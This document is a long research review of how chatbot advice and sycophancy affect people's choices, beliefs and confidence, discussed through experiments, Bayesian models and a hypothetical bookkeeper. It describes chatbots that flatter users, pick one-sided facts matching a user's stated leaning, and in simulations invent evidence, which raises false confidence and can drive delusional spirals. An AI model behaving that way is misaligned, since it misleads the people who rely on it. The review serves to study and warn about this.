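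The chatbot's disadvantage was concentrated among the 35% of participants who said they had started with no particular event in mind. In this group, chatbot users valued their choice about $16 less than menu users and about $21 less than people with both tools. People who said they had wanted a specific artist or team did equally well with the chatbot, the menu, or both. Participants described their intentions only after searching, so a frustrating search may have influenced their answers.

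This is closer to Nguyen's epistemic bubble, in which something relevant is missing by accident. Allu and Kagan call it an echo chamber, but nobody's existing view grew stronger. They are careful about what caused the lower valuations. People who searched more categories tended to value their event more, but they may have been keener to find a good one. Chatbot users also had to ask a new question to look at another category, while menu users only had to click once. That extra effort would reduce the number of categories chatbot users searched even if they knew what was available.

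A larger experiment found that AI widened what people saw. In late 2024, the Washington Post showed some readers an AI answer above the usual results when they searched its website, while a comparison group saw only the results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers. It measured breadth as an "effective number" of topics, which is four for someone who divides their reading equally among four topics and lower for someone who concentrates on one of them. This number averaged 5.55 for readers who got AI answers and 4.58 for the comparison group. Readers with AI answers also had more topics in common with one another.

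That increase depends on counting an AI answer as read once it appears on the screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' range of topics did not differ significantly between the groups. More topics also don't necessarily mean more points of view, since a summary can cover five subjects and give only one side of each. Still, Lee and colleagues found no sign that AI answers narrowed the range of topics, perhaps because the newspaper added the answers to the ordinary search results instead of replacing them. Similarly, people choosing events did well when they had both the chatbot and the menu.

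### Political knowledge

People may learn just as much with a chatbot, even if they look less widely. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers also ran the British trial of personal advice, tested this on politics. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK to rate true and false statements about four issues, including immigration and climate change. Participants then researched two of the issues with either a chatbot or an internet search, and rated the statements again.

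Research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, and chatbots and web search helped about equally. In the researchers' statistical model, the gain from researching an issue was 0.26, and the difference between the tools was only 0.02. The plausible range for that difference was −0.09 to 0.13, so either tool's advantage could have been a third or more of the whole gain. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance that differences of up to 0.05 were negligible, but their data cannot rule out somewhat larger ones. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for web search users. In a separate experiment, people learned about as much from a chatbot told to support their existing beliefs as from an ordinary one.

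This fits with the 2024 experiments, in which chatbot users asked more leading questions but did not change their opinions. People can also judge true and false statements well after reading only one side, if that side is accurate. The British study did not count how many viewpoints people came across.

### How far this applies to personal decisions

The result on political knowledge probably applies to the factual parts of the bookkeeper's question, such as how much notice she must give. A chatbot may well inform her about these as accurately as a search would. But a true-or-false test cannot show whether a chatbot would help her with the part that depends on her values.

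Leading questions could be a bigger problem in personal decisions than in politics. Leung and Urminsky expect wording to matter most when beliefs can still change and when opposite questions get different answers, and both conditions hold for someone undecided about quitting her job. She would also put far more of her own slant into a chat than into a search box. She might search for "quit job without another lined up" but write a chatbot three paragraphs about her manager. The chatbot would have to work from her account, though none of these experiments measured the effect of such an account.

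The events experiment probably applies best to people who don't yet know what they want. The bookkeeper thinks she must quit or stay, and may never ask about moving to another branch or working four days a week. But the comparison is less unfavorable to chatbots in her case, because no website lists all her options. Allu and Kagan's chatbot could recommend only events from the catalogue, chosen for how closely they matched the request, whereas an ordinary chatbot can suggest something she didn't ask about.

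Most of these experiments also had people use one tool at a time, which they don't usually do. *The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), a study by employees of the company Scrunch AI, tracked the browsing of volunteers in the US and Britain for a month. The average user visited no other web page in 34% of chatbot sessions and 20% of search sessions. People may bring different questions to a chatbot, so this does not show that it stopped them from looking elsewhere. When they did visit other pages in a chatbot session, they did so more often before turning to the chatbot than after. Someone who reads first has already seen some of what the chatbot might leave out, but has less chance to check its answer.

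## How agreement raises confidence: opinion experiments, a rule-guessing task and two models

A chatbot that tends to agree with users can give a one-sided answer even to a neutrally worded question if it has information about which way the user leans. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how such answers affect political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. After a short conversation with a chatbot told to agree with them, people held slightly more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. An ordinary chatbot did not make opinions significantly more extreme.

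### Three experiments on political opinions

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty, both before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate their views, and another's to question those views and open people up to other perspectives. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a comparison group talked to it about owning cats and dogs.

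The pets group provides a comparison that the experiments on apologising lacked, since everyone in those experiments received advice about their conflict. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with the pets group, the sycophantic chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. Nearly half of the five-point difference in extremity between the two chatbots therefore came from the disagreeable one making people more moderate.

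Iyer gives no figure for the disagreeable chatbot's effect on certainty. According to the abstract of the preprint's first version, disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. Hedrih (2026) later reported the same in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

Rathje and colleagues had predicted that GPT-4o would make opinions more extreme even without instructions, but it had no significant effect. The first experiment therefore shows how a chatbot told to flatter can affect people's views on gun control, but it doesn't show that the ordinary product was having that effect. Without instructions, GPT-4o may have been more even-handed about gun control than about personal conflicts, where Cheng and colleagues found it about as approving as a chatbot told to agree.

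The second experiment switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used GPT-5 with 1,019 new people. Rathje and colleagues also found that sycophantic chatbots made people more likely to rate themselves above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations were about politics. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If a flattering chat raised the bookkeeper's opinion of her own judgment, she might check her next decision less carefully, but the experiments did not test this.

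### Facts and praise

A sycophantic reply usually validates the person and also gives reasons for their view. For example, it tells the bookkeeper that her frustration makes sense and gives her reasons to quit. Rathje and colleagues separated the two in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and chatbots built on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots presented facts about the political issue, while others only validated or challenged the person.

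People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than people who used the disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. The researchers conclude that one-sided facts make people more extreme and more certain, while validation makes the conversation more enjoyable. As reported, these comparisons involve two slanted chatbots, so they do not show how much of the gap came from favourable facts entrenching people's opinions and how much from unfavourable facts moderating them.

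*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports similar results from an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank the candidates. The researchers separately varied whether an AI search tool gave information for or against this kind of voting and whether its tone was neutral or flattering. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and the flattering tone had a smaller but significant effect. Few people have firm views on ranked-choice voting, so the information probably had more influence than it would on abortion.

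These findings fit the experiments on apologising, where the verdict made a difference but a warm tone made no detectable one. A chatbot with a neutral tone could therefore still entrench the bookkeeper's view if it kept choosing facts that support it.

Opposing facts may not moderate everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The researchers' exploratory reading of the conversations suggested that people with moderate views were more easily convinced, while some with extreme views held them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. An opposing chatbot may also have a delayed effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that people who first talked to a chatbot that opposed their views shifted their position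 more in a later discussion with other people than those whose chatbot had reinforced their views.

### Why agreeable examples teach nothing

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that someone could reason perfectly well from a sycophantic chatbot's examples, without favoring beliefs that suit them, and still become more confident in something false.

Their imagined user is a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. The user considers several hypotheses and gives each a probability. When a new example arrives, the user multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely that example would be if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols:

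p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user already knew, d₁ is the new example, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the examples come from the world, a user who follows this rule gradually comes to favour the hypothesis that best predicts them. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, the user's confidence in it approaches 100%.

Now suppose the user tells the chatbot their current guess, h*, and the chatbot picks an example that fits it. The example then comes from p(d | h*), the distribution of examples expected if the guess were right, instead of from the world. The user doesn't know this and updates as usual.

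In an invented example, the bookkeeper wants to know how things turn out for people who quit without another job. She thinks either 80% or 40% of such stories end well. The true figure is 40%, but from what she has heard so far, she gives the optimistic view a 60% chance. A happy story is twice as likely if the optimistic view is right (0.8 compared with 0.4), so each one doubles the odds she gives that view. An unhappy story is only a third as likely (0.2 compared with 0.6), so each one divides those odds by three.

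If the chatbot picks ten stories at random from real life, about four will be happy and six unhappy, and her confidence in the optimistic view will fall from 60% to 3%. But if she says she thinks quitting usually works out, and the chatbot picks stories to match, about eight will be happy and two unhappy, and her confidence will rise to 98%. Although all ten stories may be true, she has learned nothing about quitting, because the chatbot would have chosen the same mixture however often quitting really works out.

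Suppose a hundred people start with the same beliefs as the bookkeeper. Batista and Griffiths assume that a person's chance of stating a guess matches how probable they think it is, so 60 tell the chatbot that quitting usually works out and 40 tell it the opposite. After each person gets ten stories that match their guess, the 60 are about 98% sure of the optimistic view, while the 40 give it only a 3% chance. Almost everyone has become very sure, but the 40 who are right are right because of their first guess, and the group's average is still about 60%, no closer to the truth than before.

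Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the average belief in a hypothesis after one more example, and the right side is the belief before it. The probability that the chatbot produces a particular example is the sum of p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀) over every guess h* that people might state. Bayes' rule divides by the same sum when it rescales the user's beliefs, so the two sums cancel and leave the user's original belief, which is the right side.

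This is close to a mathematical version of Nguyen's bootstrapped corroboration, in which agreement carries no information because it was guaranteed. The user's only mistake is to think that the examples come from the world, and the effect doesn't require vanity or a wish to be right. The mistake is a large one, though, and a user who suspected it would not gain the same confidence.

### The 2-4-6 task

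To find out whether real people behave like this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to work it out by proposing other sets of three. Most people guessed something like "increasing even numbers" and tested sets that fitted their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The actual rule was only that the numbers increase, so each test seemed to confirm the guess. People rarely tried a set that would have shown it was too narrow.

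In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and an AI agent running on GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. Each of the 557 participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be right. They then did the same with two more sets of numbers. The researchers asked only for sets that fit the true rule, so the agent could mislead people only through its choice of examples. The table shows the results for four of the five groups.

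| Examples the chatbot gave | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sets chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Someone who guessed "the numbers go up by two" might next see 8, 10, 12 from the confirming chatbot and 2, 8, 14 from the contradicting one. Even among people who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one.

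Random examples helped about three in ten people find the answer. The rest failed, but they could tell that something was wrong with their guess, which may be the more useful result for anyone seeking advice. The group as a whole became far less confident. With the ordinary chatbot, more than nine in ten people were wrong, and average confidence rose.

The ordinary chatbot's group and the random group ended up 62 points apart in confidence, but only about five points of that gap came from the ordinary chatbot making people more confident. No group tried to work out the rule without a chatbot's examples.

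In the fifth group, the chatbot enthusiastically validated people's thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to show. Its users found the rule 11.8% of the time, somewhat more often than users of the ordinary chatbot. Praise alone therefore doesn't seem to have stopped people from finding the rule, which fits Rathje and colleagues' third experiment.

It is also unclear whether the ordinary chatbot chose its examples to please the user. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a request for help with a guess as a request to illustrate that guess. It may also have continued the pattern, since 8, 10, 12 is a likely continuation of 2, 4, 6. The effect on the user is the same whatever the cause, but training a model to flatter less would not necessarily change how it picks examples.

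Some of the comparisons are weaker than they look in the table. People did not find the rule significantly more often with contradicting examples than with confirming ones. Those using the ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than those using the contradicting one only on a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Batista and Griffiths report that the ordinary and confirming chatbots were statistically equivalent, but they treated any difference in discovery rates smaller than about 12 percentage points as negligible, and 12 points is twice the ordinary chatbot's entire discovery rate. The large gap between the ordinary chatbot and random examples is much more secure. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group), but not enough to explain a fivefold difference.

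The puzzle took a typical participant about five minutes, and nothing depended on the answer. People may defend a view about their own lives more stubbornly than a guess about numbers, or they may check the evidence more carefully because a mistake would have serious consequences.

### How a perfect reasoner can spiral

In Batista and Griffiths' model, the user learns nothing because every example comes from the user's own guess. Real chatbots also give plenty of accurate information, which ought to pull users back towards the truth. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a chatbot that flatters only some of the time. They wanted to explain why some people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One such person, an accountant named Eugene Torres,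 started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

In the model, a user is trying to decide between two possibilities, one true and one false, and starts out giving each a 50% chance. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If they currently give the false view a 70% chance, they state it with 70% probability.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
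3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, believing that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

The chatbot does not favor either view. A spiral can start when a run of misleading evidence makes the user more likely to state the false view. A sycophantic reply then supports that view, which makes the user even more likely to state it next time.

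Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user ever became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, so to become that sure, a user needs 12 more pieces supporting the falsehood than supporting the truth. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and more often still as sycophancy increased. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up sure of the falsehood and the rest sure of the truth, depending on which opinion they had stated first. The average belief stayed at 50%, as in Batista and Griffiths' proof.

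To test whether invented evidence could explain the spirals without flattery, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It produced some spirals, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every level.

### When the chatbot states only facts

Chandra and colleagues tested one possible remedy by simulating a sycophantic chatbot that could not invent evidence but could still choose which true piece to report. Spirals became less common, but their rate still rose with the level of sycophancy.

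In the model, when the user states the false view, the chatbot chooses between two pieces of evidence, each with a 40% chance of supporting that view. At least one piece will support it 64% of the time (one minus 0.6 × 0.6), whereas an impartial chatbot would report evidence for it only 40% of the time. A user who has drifted towards the wrong answer will therefore mostly hear true facts that support it. Checking those facts would not help, because they would all be correct.

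A bookkeeper who asked for sources would be in the same position. If the chatbot tells her that people who change employers often get larger pay rises, and links to a good study, she can't tell from the link that the chatbot left out another good study about people who quit without an offer.

### When the user expects flattery

The other remedy is to tell users that chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues simulated an informed user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters. This user looks for signs of flattery to estimate how sycophantic the chatbot is, while also weighing the evidence.

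Knowing about the flattery made spirals much rarer than they were for the trusting user at every level of sycophancy. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the rate fell again, because the informed user soon detects a chatbot that nearly always agrees, largely ignores it and stays undecided. Occasional flattery is harder to detect, and a sensible user cannot simply ignore a chatbot that is also informative much of the time.

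Surprisingly, combining the two remedies worked less well than informing the user alone. An informed user was more likely to spiral with a chatbot that states only facts than with one that invents evidence. Chandra and colleagues think this is because flattery is harder to detect in selected facts than in fabrications.

They compare the informed user to a judge in a well-known economic model. In that model, a prosecutor who must report truthfully but can choose what to investigate can raise the conviction rate, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The judge still has to act on the evidence presented because it is informative.

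The remaining danger is small, though. If a user starts out undecided and correctly understands how a chatbot might behave, their chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most about 1%, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. This limit follows from probability theory. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the remedies bring the rate close to what it would be with an impartial chatbot, but argue that even a very slight increase could affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

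Real users are probably less consistent than the informed user in the model. Torres and Allan Brooks, another user who spiralled, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but carried on anyway. Warning labels on flattering replies did not reliably make the replies less influential. But people who expect flattery can discount it, and Conlon and Schwardmann conclude from their experiments that the useful information in a chatbot's advice generally outweighs its sycophancy.

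The simulations show that spirals can happen without any faulty reasoning, but not how often they do. For 100 rounds, the user in the model hears about the question only from the chatbot. A user whose sister mentioned one awkward fact every week would have an independent source that the chatbot could not filter. Chandra and colleagues note that users who start out more confident of the truth spiral less often.

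### Conversations that reduced false beliefs

If people respond to evidence as these models assume, a chatbot that chooses its evidence to correct them should be able to weaken false beliefs, even strongly held ones. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found that a chatbot could do this in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landings were faked.

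Participants described a theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. An AI summarised the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI instructed to argue against the belief, and rated it again. People whose first rating was below 50 were not included.

In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, average confidence in the theory fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9. In a comparison group that talked to the AI about firefighters, the medical system, or cats and dogs, it fell by 1.4 points. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large for a single conversation. Most people who had started above the midpoint of the scale still leaned towards the theory afterwards, but 23.1% ended below the midpoint, compared with 1.5% in the comparison group.

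In the first experiment, with 1,290 people and an older GPT-4 model, Costello and colleagues tried to find out which part of the conversation reduced belief. They changed one feature at a time and compared each version with the standard conversation, which reduced belief by 10.9 points.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
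| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective. Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who doubted the official account of the September 11 attacks to think of the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In a statistical analysis of the conversations, factual rebuttals and credible sources were associated with larger drops in belief, while building rapport made no difference.

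The effect did not require a back-and-forth conversation either. In the second experiment, some people received a single message written to address their own reasons for believing the theory. This message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 58%.

Costello and colleagues could detect only fairly large differences between versions, about six or seven points in the first experiment, so they may have missed smaller effects of tone or framing. The instruction to avoid facts also removed reasoning and sources, so the experiment can't establish which of these was needed. The participants had volunteered for online studies, so they may have been more open to argument than the most committed believers.

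This is strong evidence that conversations with AI don't always reinforce what people already think. It also counts against the view that people with entrenched beliefs ignore evidence. Even people who rated the theory as very important to their worldview became less confident in it. People who distrusted AI also became less confident, though their confidence fell less than that of people who trusted it.

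The results of the conspiracy experiments are still compatible with the finding that sycophantic chatbots entrench people. Costello and colleagues told their AI to argue against the user, while Rathje and colleagues told theirs to agree. In both cases, facts accounted for most of the effect on opinions, and the chatbot's instructions determined which facts people heard. Neither the conspiracy experiments nor the mathematical models show how an ordinary chatbot would choose its facts if a user mentioned a false belief without asking the chatbot to test it.

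### Personal choices and slow feedback

The AI in the conspiracy experiments could draw on decades of public records about the moon landings, but it would have no such record of the bookkeeper's manager. If she says that the manager resents her experience, the chatbot can offer other explanations, but it has no independent facts to rebut her with. If it agrees, it may add that resentful managers often leave people out of meetings. She may then remember a meeting she was left out of and count it as new evidence. As in Batista and Griffiths' proof, the chatbot's example comes from the user's own guess. It describes what she would expect to see if she were right, not anything the chatbot has observed.

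She can correct the factual part of her decision more easily. There is public evidence on whether five months of savings would cover a typical job search, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that she would take it seriously even if it were unwelcome. She could also ask the chatbot about this before revealing which way she leans. In both models the problem begins when the user states an opinion, so if she withholds hers, the chatbot has less to agree with. This is hard to do because most people explain a problem by complaining about it, which reveals their opinion.

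Slow feedback makes this worse. In the 2-4-6 task, a contradictory example could arrive within a minute, and random examples quickly made people doubt their guesses. The bookkeeper might exchange thirty messages with a chatbot in one evening, then wait months to learn whether anyone will hire her, and by then she may have resigned. Even a bad outcome would be hard to learn from, since she could blame the job market instead of her decision. She could get some feedback sooner by applying for two jobs while still employed, or by asking a colleague whether the manager treats everyone that way. Neither answer would depend on what she had told the chatbot.

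None of these experiments measured confidence in a real personal decision over time. The closest evidence is the three-week trial, in which the sycophantic chatbot did not make people more certain than the neutral one did. This suggests that agreement raises confidence less in real users than in the trusting user in the simulations, perhaps because real users also hear from other people between conversations. But participants picked a topic for each conversation and may seldom have returned to the same one. Someone who asks about the same manager every night for three weeks is more like the simulated user, and no trial has yet followed people who do that.

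## Thirty decisions: advice that flattered people but brought them closer together

Across thirty different decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after talking to an ordinary chatbot than people with opposite leanings who got no advice. This happened even though the chatbot mostly gave people arguments for what they already wanted to do. The result is the main evidence against the echo chamber prediction, which is that a chatbot's agreement entrenches people and so moves those with opposite leanings further apart. It comes from a direct comparison with using no chatbot, which many experiments on flattery lack.

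### One decision from start to finish

In March 2026, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions, which a computer picked at random from the thirty. The economist Benjamin Enke and colleagues had assembled the thirty tasks for an earlier study, so the new researchers could not choose tasks that suited their hypothesis. Participants split money with a stranger, estimated a tax bill, rated an economic policy or said what they would pay for coffee. In 24 of the tasks the choice could have real consequences, because the researchers carried out one of each person's decisions at the end.

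In one task, people decided how many dull jobs to commit to, up to 20. Each job paid 25 cents for counting the 1s in a table of numbers. After reading the description, people said whether they were leaning towards more jobs or fewer. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary ("baseline") chatbot, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Finally, they made their choice and rated how certain they were that it was the best one for them. Over the ten tasks, each person experienced all three conditions several times.

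Both chatbots ran on either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o and had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one also had to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each chat opened with a ready-made message describing the task and the person's leaning. People could edit this message, but about 86% sent it unchanged.

One person who leaned towards more jobs asked the baseline chatbot how long the work would take. It estimated 20 to 40 minutes for the full $5 and warned that the work might drag. When the person suggested treating the ones as needles in a haystack, it responded enthusiastically. When they mentioned that they couldn't back out later, it advised them to pick a number they were sure they could finish, and they settled on 10. Another person, who leaned towards fewer jobs, used the more sycophantic chatbot. It called the plan sensible, praised the person for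 making a thoughtful choice, and gave no reason to do more. That person took on four jobs.

### Measuring the gap

Nobody can tell from one person's choice whether the chatbot influenced it, because nobody knows what that person would have chosen otherwise. The researchers therefore measured divergence, the gap between the average choices of people who leaned opposite ways, and compared it for people who had and had not chatted with the chatbot.

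Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean towards more counting jobs take 13 on average and people who lean towards fewer take 7, a gap of 6. With a chat, the averages are 12.3 and 7.6, a gap of 4.7, so the advice has shrunk the gap by 1.3 jobs. To compare results measured in jobs, dollars and percentages, the researchers divide each one by the standard deviation of the choices people made without a chat. If that standard deviation is 6 jobs, the gap has shrunk by 0.22 standard deviations.

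These job numbers are invented, but 0.22 is the average result across the thirty tasks. Without a chat, people who leaned high and people who leaned low were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The baseline chatbot moved the first group down by 0.11 and the second up by 0.10, which closed about a fifth of the gap.

### What the two chatbots did

To check how slanted the advice was, the researchers listed 201 arguments people might consider in the thirty tasks and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised. The model's judgments matched those of human raters 79% of the time, and the human raters agreed with one another 73% of the time.

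Sixty-two percent of the arguments the baseline chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, or about five for every three against. It also tended to agree with people and flatter them in all thirty tasks. This slant was typical of the 102 other models the researchers tested.

The table compares each chatbot with no chat. Apart from the first row, the figures are in standard deviations.

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
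|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the person's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two sides' choices | 0.22 smaller | 0.03 smaller (not significant) |
| Errors on tasks with a correct answer | 0.12 smaller | 0.10 smaller |
| Confidence on tasks with a correct answer | 0.16 higher | 0.17 higher |
| Confidence on tasks without one | 0.13 higher | 0.20 higher |

The gap shrank in 25 of the thirty tasks. In 10 of those, the change was at least marginally significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a change that large less than 10% of the time. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed an increase that met the same standard. With thirty tasks and such a lenient test, one or two such increases would be unsurprising even if the chatbot had no effect.

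The figure of 0.22 depends partly on how the researchers scored three yes-or-no tasks. In one of these, people choose whether to cooperate with a stranger or betray them for a larger payment. Most people who lean towards cooperating would cooperate without a chat, so if a chat changes their choice, it can only move them towards betrayal. Even random changes of mind would then look like convergence. When the researchers scored these three tasks by people's certainty instead of their choices, the average convergence fell by about a third, to about 0.14, which is still clearly different from zero.

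Flattery did affect people's choices. The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the convergence, but it did not push choices further apart than they were without a chat. The data rule out all but a very small push of that kind, at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

Flattery did leave people further apart in how certain they were. Participants also rated their certainty that the right choice lay above or below a set point, such as giving away half the money. On this measure, the more sycophantic chatbot left the two sides 0.12 standard deviations further apart than no chat did, while the baseline chatbot did not widen the gap. Similarly, Rathje and colleagues found that a flattering chatbot made people surer of their political opinions. Someone who is surer of a choice may be harder to talk out of it later, even if the choice itself has not changed.

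### What other researchers had expected

The researchers described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked them to predict the result. About 85% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming it was, 82% predicted it would push choices apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. Predictions were similar between senior and junior researchers, and between economists and computer scientists.

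The researchers acknowledge that asking about sycophancy just before asking for the prediction may have led some experts to give sycophancy too much weight. Even so, the 110 experts who also made predictions for individual tasks expected some divergence in every type of task, and most of all in the moral ones. This answers the objection that anybody could have seen these tasks were too dry for flattery to matter.

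Most of the experts who predicted convergence were wrong about the reason. They expected people to recognize the flattery and react against it. If that were the cause, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced much less.

### How a flattered user can still learn something

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model to explain the result. In it, the chatbot has useful information but slants it towards what the user wants to hear, and the user expects this slant.

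Suppose the bookkeeper, who wants to quit, thinks a job search would take three months, and a colleague who wants to stay thinks it would take nine. They ask the same chatbot, whose evidence points to six. It shades its answer one month toward each person's view, telling her five and him seven. Both expect a month of flattery, so she adds a month, he subtracts one, and both arrive at six. If each gives that figure the same weight as their own estimate, she ends up at four and a half months and he at seven and a half. The gap between them falls from six months to three, as it would have if the chatbot had told them both six.

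In general, the advice changes the gap by

w × [2(β − β̄) − Δμ]

Here w is the weight people give the advice, β is how far the chatbot shades its answer, β̄ is how far people expect it to, and Δμ is the gap they started with. In the example, that is ½ × [2(1 − 1) − 6], or minus three months. The table shows the results for other amounts of shading.

| Actual shading | Shading people expect | Gap after advice (6 months before) |
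|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |
| 1 month | None | 4 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 5 months | 1 month | 7 months |

In this model, flattery pushes people apart only when they don't expect it. If everyone knew that chatbots shaded their answers by five months, that shading would do no harm. This also explains how the same chatbot can leave people unharmed on average while extra flattery still sways them. The third row resembles the case of the more sycophantic chatbot, which flattered people more than they were used to.

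The model's result is more optimistic than those of Batista and Griffiths or Chandra and colleagues, mainly because its assumptions are more optimistic. It assumes that every reply contains real evidence beneath the flattery, unlike the examples in Batista and Griffiths' model, and that the user corrects for the flattery before drawing a conclusion.

Even here, though, flattery makes the advice less reliable. People may know how much chatbots flatter on average but not how much a particular reply does, so a sensible user gives the advice less weight. In the model, if people are as unsure about the flattery as they are about the job market, and the chatbot's evidence is equally uncertain, the weight falls from a half to a third. The gap then shrinks only to four months. The bookkeeper learns less than she would from a plain-spoken adviser, although she isn't misled on average.

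### Whether people really discount flattery

The main result, that people moved closer together, is good evidence that the advice contained information but weak evidence that people corrected for its slant. As the second row of the table shows, people who took the chatbot entirely at its word would still move closer together, from six months to four, because one month of shading is small compared with their disagreement.

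The researchers' evidence that people discount flattery comes from comparing frequent and less frequent AI users. With the baseline chatbot, people who used AI at least weekly converged by 0.26 standard deviations, and those who used it less often converged by 0.10. The researchers suggest that regular users have learned how much chatbots flatter. But regular users also found the chats considerably more useful, and in the model, people who give advice more weight converge more, whether or not they discount flattery.

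Another comparison fits discounting better. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people who already asked AI for personal advice still converged by about 0.11, while those who did not already ask for it showed no convergence. Perhaps the first group had more practice in ignoring praise. But this evidence is mixed, because the more sycophantic chatbot affected weekly users and less frequent users alike.

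Other studies suggest that people notice agreement without becoming suspicious of it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with either GPT-5.5 or another participant. People rated the AI's advice as more in line with their initial opinion, and more reassuring about it, than the human's. The AI did affirm their plans more often, in 87% of conversations compared with 47% for human advisers. But the more agreement people perceived, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they discounted flattery.

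That habit may come from ordinary life. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports experiments in which people who could not check an adviser's accuracy judged it by whether the adviser agreed with them. This works well when the adviser has reached a view independently, but fails with a chatbot that already knows which way the user is leaning.

People may also differ too much for an average to describe them. Enke tested whether people allow for evidence they have not been shown. According to *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018), most of his participants either ignored the missing evidence completely or corrected for it fully. If chatbot users are similar, a moderate average could combine a group that sees through flattery with a group that believes all of it. Some users do see through it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic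 Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions about ChatGPT, some people complained that its approval had become meaningless because it would approve of anything. Such complaints about trust made up only 1.3% of the discussions, but people who quietly discount praise have little reason to post about it.

### Other explanations for the convergence

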